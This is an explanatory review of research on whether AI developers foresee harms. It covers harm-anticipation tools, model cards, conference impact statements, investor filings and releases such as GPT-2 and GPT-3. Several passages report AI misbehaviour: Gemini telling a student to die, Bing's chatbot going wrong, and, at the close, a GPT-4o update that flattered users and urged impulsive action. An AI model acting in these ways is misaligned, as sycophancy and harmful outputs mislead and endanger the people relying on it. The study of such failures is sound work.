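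The products people build with AI also change quickly. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) collected AI products from Product Hunt, a website where makers announce new products, and used the language model GPT-4o to sort them by type. Autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, made up 1% of the products from May 2023 to October 2024 and 18% of those added from then until June 2026. The collection misses most products that companies use internally, and GPT-4o may have sorted some products wrongly. Still, someone who studied the products of 2023 to predict the harms of 2026 would have seen very few agents.

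Unplanned use seems to contribute to many recorded AI incidents, though fewer than unreliable models do. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), a study of people who build products on other companies' models, analysed a public database of AI incidents. More than half involved an unreliable model, and 30.9% involved irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance. About 15% involved both. Many of the reliability failures are easy to foresee, and the study concludes that developers could have prevented some of them by applying existing research.

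### The drug designers who had not considered misuse

Experts can know a system thoroughly and still overlook a use for it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to design molecules for medicines. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited it to speak about how such technology could be misused. While preparing the talk, the company's researchers found that their software could also design highly toxic compounds, though they did not make any (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*).

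King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers on the possibility of misuse: "The thought had never previously struck us." They had spent decades using computers to improve health, and nobody had trained them to consider misuse. In Merton's terms, their ignorance came partly from their values, because people who see their work as healing have little reason to imagine it causing harm.

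The researchers had missed the danger mainly because they hadn't thought to ask about it, rather than because they lacked knowledge. Once outsiders asked, the researchers quickly found the answer with software they already had. People who worked on chemical weapons had already thought of the danger, so in a sense the harm was foreseeable, but not by the people who controlled the software. The case doesn't show that an attacker would have succeeded, since turning a computer design into a weapon takes further work.

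Urbina and colleagues recommended better ethical training for science students, discussion of misuse at major conferences, and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. They also suggested that researchers offer models through an interface they control and share code and data only on request. This would limit access to one kind of model after experts had recognised a specific danger, but a supplier can't take the same precaution against a use nobody has thought of.

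### What computer scientists do to anticipate harm

The drug designers were not unusual. Do and colleagues interviewed researchers from 10 North American universities for 30 to 45 minutes each. Half were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or recent graduates in research posts. Nine worked mainly in AI, and nine had released at least one system to the public.

All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work cause some. Yet none routinely looked for them in advance. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. They mostly thought about them when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement. Otherwise, the subject came up when somebody happened to raise a concern in a meeting.

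The researchers were better at reacting to unexpected consequences. Thirteen described how one had changed their later decisions. Some repaired a system or consulted an expert, and others abandoned a project. One changed research topic after Reddit users commenting on a video of the work raised an issue the researcher had not considered. This somewhat supports the argument that showing work to many people reveals what experts miss, although the researchers learned only after they had made the work public.

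Several things kept them from looking earlier. They had no method for doing so, and none had used the existing sets of cards that prompt designers to imagine a product's effects. They were under pressure to publish quickly. Many also thought somebody else was responsible. Several relied on their university's ethics board, but under US rules, these boards must protect study participants and may not review a study's effects on society. Some students assumed their supervisors would have spotted any problems, while some professors assumed ethics courses had taught students how to spot them.

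A professor who worked on language technology said that worrying about her research's negative consequences did not make sense because the research was meant to reduce a problem. Others thought their work was too preliminary to do damage, but none could say at what stage it would need scrutiny. One student had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The student had not anticipated this, but came to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

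Do and colleagues interviewed a small, deliberately chosen sample, so their numbers can't be taken as rates for the whole profession. The interviewees also worked at universities, while AI companies have safety staff and more to fear from a public scandal. Do and colleagues suggest that academics may have less incentive than companies to look for harm. But people interviewed about ethics usually have a reason to exaggerate how careful they are, which makes it more believable that none of these researchers looked. We can't learn from the interviews how many harms they would have found if they had tried.

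### Failures of imagination

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked everyone who submitted a paper to discuss its possible misuses and the consequences of failure. Boyarskaya and colleagues read early versions of 35 accepted papers.

Many of the statements were narrow. Some writers treated "benefits" as benefits to companies or governments and "harm" as war or mass disaster, which left out ordinary people who might lose a job or suffer an insult. Some blamed future engineers or malicious users for anything that could go wrong. Others used the statement to advertise their method, or said that theoretical work was exempt. A few did better by giving concrete examples of harm, admitting what they could not know, or asking whether their safeguards might cause new problems.

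Boyarskaya and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty to what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called "failures of imagination", by which they mean visions of the future too simple to capture how complicated it will be. A developer may think carefully about a system's users and forget the other people it affects. For example, a website that ranks academics affects the academics as well as the students who read it, and a music service's recommendations affect musicians' incomes.

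They suggest asking, for a particular setting, who could be affected, how much control those people have, and how the system's output could hurt them. They also want developers to put these questions to those people. They are wary of general checklists, which can leave out whatever their writers failed to imagine and discourage people who use them from looking further.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Boyarskaya and colleagues do not say how many of the 35 statements had each fault, and they call their explanation a conjecture. People may also write thin statements because they are in a hurry, or because candour might hurt their chances of publication. Better imagination would change little in those cases. No one checked the statements against what later happened, so a narrow statement about harmless mathematics may have been accurate.

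### Generating harms for each person affected

The tool AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI") is meant to make up for limited imagination by working through the possibilities systematically. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the algorithm that the UK government used in 2020 to replace cancelled school exams. About 40% of students got lower grades than expected, poorer students suffered disproportionately, and the government withdrew the results after protests. To foresee this, officials would have had to consider several ways the algorithm could go wrong for students, families and universities.

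AHA! starts from a short description of how an organisation plans to use an AI system, and a list of mistakes the system could make. A language model suggests people who might be affected, and the tool makes a table with a row for each of them and a column for each mistake. It writes the beginning of a story in every cell. For a hiring system, the reader of one cell might have to imagine being a qualified applicant whom the system wrongly rejected, and explain how this could cause harm. Paid online workers and the language model GPT-3 then complete the stories, and the development team reviews the results.

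Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five imagined systems, for hiring, loans, medical diagnosis, moderating social media and monitoring messages at work. They collected 4,113 answers and judged only 7% to be nonsense or not really harms. The harms described often depended on the kind of mistake the system made. When a moderation system missed abusive posts, the answers tended to describe insults to particular groups, and when it wrongly flagged harmless posts, they more often described lost opportunities.

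Workers and GPT-3 together described a wider variety of harms than either did alone. For the system that monitored messages, each source alone found about 14 types of harm per affected group, and the two together found about 19. But the combined list was also about twice as long, because each source had completed every story three times. Buçinca and colleagues would have found some of the extra variety by collecting twice as many answers from one source.

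Nine professionals who worked on responsible AI, seven of them at one large technology company, also saw the results from AHA!. All nine found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on human content moderators, and another had not considered that being refused a loan could affect mental health. However, some worried that the tool replaced the work of thinking of harms with the work of reading about them. The five systems averaged about 820 answers each, so a reviewer who spent two minutes on every answer would need about 27 hours per system. Some of the professionals wanted teams to think for themselves first and use AHA! only as a check.

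In the study, AHA! produced long, varied and mostly sensible lists of harms, but the systems were imaginary, so nobody could compare the lists with later events to learn whether the harms were likely. The tool also needs a description of the planned use, which the maker of a general-purpose model lacks. And because it starts from mistakes, it would probably have missed the danger at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, where the software did what its users told it to.

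### Finding past incidents that resemble a new product

RiskLens, a tool that Tang and colleagues built, relies more on past events than on imagined ones. It searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents and controversies for those most relevant to a planned product. For an email marketing tool, for example, it recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails.

A user first describes the product. GPT-4o then classifies it by eight features, such as the technology, the industry and the intended users, having already classified every incident in the same way. A ranking model gives each incident a score:

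score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't, while s measures how similar their descriptions are. The β values are weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Sharing a technology has the largest weight of the eight features, 1.178, which would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.76 if the rest of the sum were zero. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with an AI-written account of how something similar could happen to the new product and suggestions for preventing it.

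Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens's ranking against a simpler method that looks only for similar descriptions. They asked GPT-4o which method had found the more relevant incident. On 50 products that were not in the training data, it chose RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). On 150 products from after the training period, it chose RiskLens 85.3% of the time.

These figures are less independent than they look, because GPT-4o classified the products and incidents, supplied the relevance ratings used to train the ranking model, and judged the comparisons. A person checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, but that person was on the research team. After a trial with users, the team added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and RiskLens's win rate rose to 91.4%. The team also changed the judging criteria, so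 the rise may not mean that the recommendations improved.

The trial involved 21 students and researchers familiar with AI. Each drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities they were asked about, including completeness and confidence. One said that an initial "gut feeling" had become something they could justify with evidence. But the trial had no comparison group, and nobody independent rated the plans. People who spend an extra hour on a plan may well think it has improved, whatever tool they use.

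The test on newer products shows that RiskLens still finds incidents that GPT-4o considers relevant when the products are new. It does not test foresight, because Tang and colleagues did not check whether those products went on to cause similar harm. RiskLens has an advantage over AHA! because its warnings come from real incidents, including deliberate misuse, and five incidents are far easier to read than 800 stories. Its weakness is that it can draw only on recorded harms. A record from another industry can still reveal a shared flaw, but the first case of a new kind of harm will not be in the collection.

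### How to test whether such tools predict harm

A longer list of warnings will usually include more of the harms that later occur, so a fair test has to count false alarms too. Suppose a product goes on to cause five kinds of harm. A list of 800 warnings that includes four of them is more complete than a list of 20 that includes two. But a small team could investigate all 20, while it would probably have to guess which of the 800 to take seriously.

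Researchers could store a tool's warnings before each product's launch, wait a year or two, and have people who had not seen the warnings describe what went wrong. They could then compare the tool's list with one that the developers had written unaided. RiskLens's collection includes 1,688 incidents added after its original training period, so researchers could try a rough version now on older products. However, few small products appear in incident collections, and the researchers would need a language model that had not been trained on reports of the later incidents.

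Merton's fifth cause would complicate any such test, because a warning that developers act on can look like a false alarm. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the tool to a random half of development teams and comparing the harm done by each group's products. But if 1% of products normally caused a recorded incident and the tool halved that rate, the trial would need roughly 4,700 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

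## How well do developers' stated risks match the harms on record?

Developers publish many warnings about AI, so researchers can compare what they warn about with what goes wrong. Two large studies have done this, one using the notes that accompany downloadable models and the other using the reports that companies file for investors. Both found that developers write far more about some kinds of harm than others. What we can infer about foresight from this depends on why people wrote the documents and how harms are recorded.

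### Sources of warnings and records of harm

A model card is a short document that describes an AI model's purpose, performance and limits. Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists share models for others to download, hosts hundreds of thousands of these cards. Its template has a section for risks, but developers don't have to fill it in.

Risk-factor filings are more formal. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their "material" risks in annual reports and update those descriptions during the year. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Companies can be held liable for misleading statements in these filings.

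The best-known record of harms is the AI Incident Database, where volunteer editors review cases that contributors submit, mostly from the news. The AIAAIC Repository works similarly, and the OECD runs a monitor that groups news reports into events. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the organisations that track incidents define, classify and report them inconsistently.

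Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass to reach a database: somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. Small differences at each stage compound. In a hypothetical example, if one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each filter, about 26% of cases reach the database (0.8⁶). If another kind has a 50% chance, fewer than 2% do. If both kinds were equally common, the database would hold about 17 times as many cases of the first.

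Harms are most likely to pass these filters when they are sudden and strange and happen to English-speaking people who complain publicly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. Trout and colleagues note that more attention to AI also brings in more reports, while journalists may stop covering incidents that have become routine. They suspect that the second effect is much larger.

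### What developers write in model cards

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar subjects. Of these sections, 96% were exact duplicates, and about 85% contained no real information about risk, usually because the developer had left the template blank. That leaves 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, that described what could go wrong.

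The share of cards with a risk section fell as the site grew. In October 2022, it was 17% of a much smaller set. Rao and colleagues suspect the share fell because many newer models are adaptations of older ones, and their developers reuse the original text.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates, and sort them into seven categories. Its labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50. To represent what researchers worry about, they compared the results with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, drawn from 43 academic and industry frameworks. They also compared them with 869 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database up to January 2025.

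| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | About 40% together with capability failures | 27% |
| Capability failures | 37% | About 40% together with bias | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
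| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The 40% is what remains after subtracting the researchers' other five shares.)

Developers wrote mostly about bias and capability failures, which together made up just over half of the recorded harms. Rao and colleagues take this as support for the developers' concerns. The overlap has lasted. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists both among the three most common kinds of incident in the same database.

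The third is malicious use, where developers fell furthest short. Fraud, scams and the manipulation of particular victims alone accounted for 15% of incidents, nearly four times the share of developers' mentions of risk that concerned malicious use of any kind. Their warnings about it were often vague. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to dozens of abuses and doesn't help anyone prevent them. Developers were much more precise about technical limits, such as a model's difficulty with texts above a certain length.

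Researchers gave more attention to malicious use than developers did, but they also devoted 18% of their list to social, economic and environmental harms, which made up 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues defend this emphasis as forward-looking, because such harms are slow and hard to trace and so rarely make the news. They may well be right, but if so, an incident database can't show whether the researchers' concern is justified.

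### Why these percentages do not measure foresight

A share of mentions shows how developers divide their attention. If every model card listed nine technical limits and one kind of misuse, misuse would make up only 10% of mentions, even though every developer had foreseen it. The shares also add up to 100%, so a developer who writes more about bias lowers the share for everything else.

Counting cards avoids this problem. Four per cent of 37,401 is about 1,500 mentions of malicious use. Even if each were on a different card, they would appear on only about 15% of the cards with any real content about risk, and on about 0.3% of all cards. Most developers therefore didn't write about malicious use at all, so its low figure isn't just a result of how much they wrote about bias.

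Copying also distorts the shares. After removing exact and near duplicates, Rao and colleagues were left with 3,588 distinct mentions, so each had appeared about ten times on average. If a popular model's card names a bias and a thousand people adapt the model without changing the card, the study counts that bias a thousand times, which may exaggerate how many developers thought about it.

The comparison also doesn't follow individual models over time. The incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray in 2018, which has little to do with a language model that a hobbyist posted in 2024. Many incidents happened before developers wrote the cards, so some of the warnings could describe harms that had already been in the news. A fair test of foresight would compare each card with what people later did with that model. It would also give more weight to widely used models,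 so that a voice cloner with a million downloads counted much more than a flower identifier whose card nobody read.

Rao and colleagues suggest that experts neglect malicious use because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. This explains why a developer might not predict a particular scam, but it is less convincing for fraud in general, since people have long used new means of communication to commit it. Developers may also see criminal use as somebody else's responsibility, which is how many of the computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues saw unintended consequences. Or they may not want to advertise how their model could help a fraudster. In Merton's terms, developers may leave fraud out of a model card because of ignorance or immediate interest, and the card alone doesn't show which.

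### What researchers wrote when NeurIPS asked them

Researchers have also had to write about the consequences of particular pieces of work. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 and found many weaknesses in them. Two later studies covered far more statements.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by saying a statement was not applicable. A quarter of theoretical papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The statements used more words meaning "positive" than words meaning "negative", although this is a crude measure of their content. The paper also cites a small survey in which the vast majority of researchers said they spent less than two hours on their statement.

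The statement in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, was very different. It had 4,337 words on the model's broader impact, including detailed discussions of misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's contributors had worked mainly on this analysis. A leading developer was therefore able to describe misuse of its language model at length two years before it released ChatGPT to the public.

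For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 statements and recorded their themes. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19%, effects on work in 6%, and effects on the media, mainly misinformation, in 6%. These are shares of statements, and one statement could have several themes, so they can't be compared directly with the shares in Rao and colleagues' study. But they show a similar interest in bias.

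Seventeen of the 300 statements said that the research would make a technology available to more people, and most treated this as a benefit. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one exception, from a team working on image generation, which wrote that easier access could help under-represented people create content but could also let people with less technical skill make harmful deepfakes. Another team argued that its work was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it only improved on methods already available. That may be true of one paper, but if a thousand papers each make a method slightly cheaper or easier to use, the total effect can be large even though every team can give the same excuse.

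NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. The version reproduced in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists three sources of harm for researchers to consider: a system that works as intended, one that gives wrong results, and one that somebody misuses. This is better guidance than researchers had in 2020, but they may still answer poorly. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined a similar checklist for a large conference on language technology in 2025, and found that some researchers skipped the question about risks or gave answers as thin as "Our work contains no risks".

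Careful researchers can also worry about different things from the people their work affects. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) found that the concerns in NLP researchers' ethics statements differed from those of laypeople. Only ten of the statements mentioned unemployment.

Like Boyarskaya and colleagues, these studies did not check the warnings against later harms, so they mainly show how seriously people took the task.

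### What companies tell investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a dated test. It covers 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, drawn from three databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, sorted the incidents and the companies' stated AI risks into 24 types. Its classifications closely matched the judgments of a person who checked 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

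For 1,901 incidents, a company that supplied or used the system had filings from both before and after the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for the incident's type of risk in the filings in force when it began and in the company's next regular filing. They also gave credit if the company reported the incident itself in a special filing. This puts each incident in one of four categories.

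| Category | Type disclosed before the incident? | Type disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show the difference between a covered incident and a missed one. In the covered incident, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had written in January that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", and it repeated this the next year. In the missed incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

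Companies disclosed the risk of some kinds of harm far more often than others. They disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the harm, for 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of social system harms, which damage the information people share, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because social system harms rarely give any one person a claim against the company, and so rarely cost it money. But they didn't observe what each harm cost the company, so they can't rule out that companies left out risks that mattered to investors.

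The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad groups in place of the 24 types, the share of social system harms that companies missed fell from 98% to 58%. A company that had warned of inaccurate chatbot answers, for example, was then also counted as having foreseen harm to the wider information environment. Companies still missed a smaller share of system failures, at 33%.

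### Whether chance could explain the pattern

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To account for this, Allmendinger and colleagues took each company's incidents in a given year and shuffled the risk types among them. For instance, a chatbot error might receive the risk type of a privacy breach while still counting as a system failure. They compared the shuffled types with the same company's filings, and repeated the shuffle and comparison 1,000 times.

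Chance doesn't explain why companies said so little about social system harms. Companies had previously disclosed the risk for 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms. If they were no more likely to disclose one kind of harm than another, shuffling the results should have produced similar rates, but it produced 54% and 29%. A difference between companies doesn't explain the gap either. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms, and Microsoft had done so for 60% and none.

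We can learn much less from the test about whether companies predict their own incidents. Shuffling was almost bound to reproduce the overall prior disclosure rate of 45%, as it did, because each company kept the same set of risk types and much the same filings within a year. The test shows that companies favour certain kinds of risk, but not that they foresaw which ones would cause them trouble.

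### How specific the warnings were

Many of the matched warnings were too vague to count as foresight. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models check 94 covered incidents against the text matched to each. Each model found that the text described the right kind of harm for 89 incidents, but one found a warning about the same kind of system or use for only 46, and the other for 51. For the rest, the text either made a general statement about the company's AI or warned about a different system.

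Microsoft's developers, for example, evidently had not expected the long conversations in which its Bing chatbot went wrong, but the incident counts as covered because the company had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed". If the sample is typical, companies had given a reasonably specific warning for somewhat under a quarter of the 1,901 incidents. More than half of the specific matches in the sample came from Tesla, which had told investors to expect crashes involving its driver-assistance features.

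Companies also seldom changed what they told investors after something went wrong. When they had not disclosed the risk before an incident, they added it afterwards in only 9% of cases. When they had disclosed it, they left the warning unchanged in 45% of cases, and in another 44% they made only changes that added nothing about the risk. Companies' own filings reported fewer than 2% of all the matched incidents as events that had happened. A company can repair a product without telling its investors, so this is weak evidence about whether it learned from the error.

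### Why disclosure improved

Companies now disclose much more than they used to. The share of incidents they missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For bias and other harms to the standing of social groups, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. It hardly changed for social system harms, at 99% before 2024 and 96% since.

The share of missed incidents fell because disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026, while missed incidents stayed at about 25 to 35 a quarter throughout. The fall therefore may not mean that companies have become better at foreseeing harm.

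The timing also suggests that companies were following a general trend. At the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 13% of the companies with filings in force disclosed any AI harm. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk. More than a quarter of these fell in the first three months of 2024, during annual report season, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

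Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed this risk used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, which suggests that their warnings were informative. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed. If every company warns of every AI risk, the share of missed incidents will approach zero even if developers have not become better at foreseeing harm.

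### Who disclosed the risks

Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 58% of the incidents in which they supplied the AI system, 38% of those in which they both supplied and used it, and 24% of those in which they only used it. This fits the worry that deployers understand a system less well than its developer does. Deployers may also have covered AI in general warnings about defective products, and the study would not count those warnings.

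The difference may have as much to do with particular companies as with their roles. Tesla had disclosed the risk before 93% of its incidents, and it probably raises the suppliers' figure, because private drivers do not count as deployers. Eight companies together had disclosed the risk before 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. Amazon had disclosed it for 8 of 150 incidents. One of the others was the bear-spray accident, which sent 24 Amazon workers to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident named no AI harm. An accident can be serious for the people it injures but make little difference to investors in a company of that size.

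Rao and colleagues count the same accident among the capability failures that developers rightly worried about. Both studies can be correct, because developers in general often write about unreliable systems, while the company that used this robot had told its investors nothing about the risk.

The study of filings included few cases of malicious use, the area where model cards were weakest. Malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match, partly because the records often don't identify who supplied or used the AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also found that malicious use was a common cause of harm, and that most of the incidents it studied hurt people who had not used the system themselves, whom companies have the least commercial reason to think about.

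Incident records leave out prevented harms, so the 845 covered incidents are at best harms that a company foresaw in general terms but did not prevent. Neither study can show which warnings were false alarms. By late 2026, 45% of companies had warned investors about AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons, but it would take other evidence to tell how many faced a real danger.

### The leading laboratories

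More than three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic, TikTok and X were also unregistered. The filings therefore leave out several of the developers whose foresight matters most to the case for wide access.

These laboratories publish their warnings in system cards, which are long technical reports on how they built, tested and released a model. In principle, a system card is much better evidence of foresight than a filing or a typical model card, because it covers one product, has a date, and comes from people who have tested the model closely.

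Most published reviews of system cards and similar reports have not checked whether developers' warnings came true. For example, the Norwegian research institute Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's report with four of its earlier ones and with reports from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent they were and whether outsiders could verify them.

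*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closer. It proposes a list of risks for outside auditors to examine at leading AI companies, and compares the list with the 300 newest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused no very serious harm. The match is less impressive because the categories are so broad that one of them, "unintended system behavior", would fit almost any malfunction. The list also leaves out harms from AI's effects on institutions and incentives, which overlap with the social system harms that companies rarely disclose to investors.

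Developers may also look for different dangers in their most general models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA, which develops AI models as well as chips. NVIDIA keeps a large list of hazards, drawn partly from incident databases, and says this works when a model has well-defined abilities and a known use. For frontier models, it used a separate analysis, which identified dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. This is a sensible way to look for catastrophes that have not happened yet, but a developer that concentrates on them could foresee the worst dangers correctly and still miss most of the harms recorded in incident databases.

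Researchers could test system cards much like the tools for predicting harm, by comparing each card's specific warnings with that model's later incidents. This would require good documents, and some developers have been publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose about their models, gave OpenAI 35, down from 49 in 2024. It also reports that Meta set out permitted and prohibited behaviour for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download.

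## Where did developers' expectations and events part ways?

A few well-known releases have enough dated documents to compare what the developer expected with what happened. The four below span 2019 to 2026, and a fifth case is a forecast about elections.

### GPT-2: withheld over misuse that did not follow

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI feared that people would use the model maliciously, for example to produce fake news, so it published only a small version and let a few news outlets try a demonstration of the full one. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some AI researchers called the limited release a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

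OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and watched for misuse. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the company planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version already available, changed its mind. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone do it. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined people could build a similar model themselves.

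The full release in November 2019 helps to show whether the delay had prevented any harm. No well-known case of large-scale misuse followed, so the fears about this model look mostly like a false alarm. The delay did have some benefits. For instance, OpenAI learned that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that training detectors on such text improved them.

In 2025 OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its earlier expectation of a sudden jump in AI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, disagreed. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on a sudden jump. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned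 at each one. He added that many security experts had thanked the company at the time.

The record supports Brundage on the gradual release. OpenAI also said in its 2025 statement that it withheld the model over concerns about malicious use, which make sense whether AI progresses suddenly or smoothly. Brundage was more concerned about the lesson people would draw, because he thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless it has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

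A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to be real. If a danger has a one-in-ten chance of being real and would do 50 times as much harm as a delay would, delaying is a good decision, even though it will look like a false alarm nine times out of ten. The GPT-2 case shows that OpenAI overestimated what people would do with the model, but not that nine months of caution was a mistake.

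### GPT-3: safeguards against the wrong misuse

OpenAI kept closer control of its next language model. From June 2020 it let outside developers use GPT-3 through a paid interface, starting with a small group. It reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much text they could generate.

OpenAI was thinking particularly of political disinformation. It had studied the malicious use of AI since 2018 and had worked with outside experts on influence operations, in which governments or other groups secretly try to sway public opinion. Its rules and detection systems initially focused on dangers this research had suggested, such as misleading political content. When OpenAI released Codex, a related model that writes computer code, it looked for people using the model to make malicious software.

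Almost two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Brundage co-wrote, reviewed what had happened. The company had caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some wanted spam to promote dubious medical products, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI said it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had anticipated others but underestimated how common they would be. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had listed spam as a possible misuse, so at least part of the mistake was in how OpenAI ranked the dangers.

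A mistaken expectation can shape a product's design. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI expected that a model would let them produce many more, so it capped the length of GPT-3's answers. It later let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the cap made little difference to how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can make misleading content look popular.

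Suppose the cap is 300 words. Someone who wants a 900-word propaganda article can request it in three parts with little trouble, and a request for a 30-word comment praising an article never reaches the cap, even if the user wants 5,000 different ones. But the cap does stop an honest customer from building a tool that drafts long reports. A limit on the number of requests, which OpenAI also had, would do more to stop the flood of comments.

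OpenAI described other errors. It first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less thoroughly than it might have for a product. It responded more slowly to misuse that its policies did not clearly cover. It also found that academic tests of language models often missed dangers that came up in practice.

The review is unusually frank, but it covers only the misuse OpenAI detected and does not give the number of cases of each kind. Influence operations try to stay hidden and may have been harder to catch than a person selling pills, so the review does not establish that disinformation was a false alarm. Some of GPT-3's other misuses were unforeseen, while others were foreseen but not prevented. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers, the company could drop a useless limit and start looking for medical spam.

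### GPT-4o: a warning that testers could not put into numbers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear). Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this happened.

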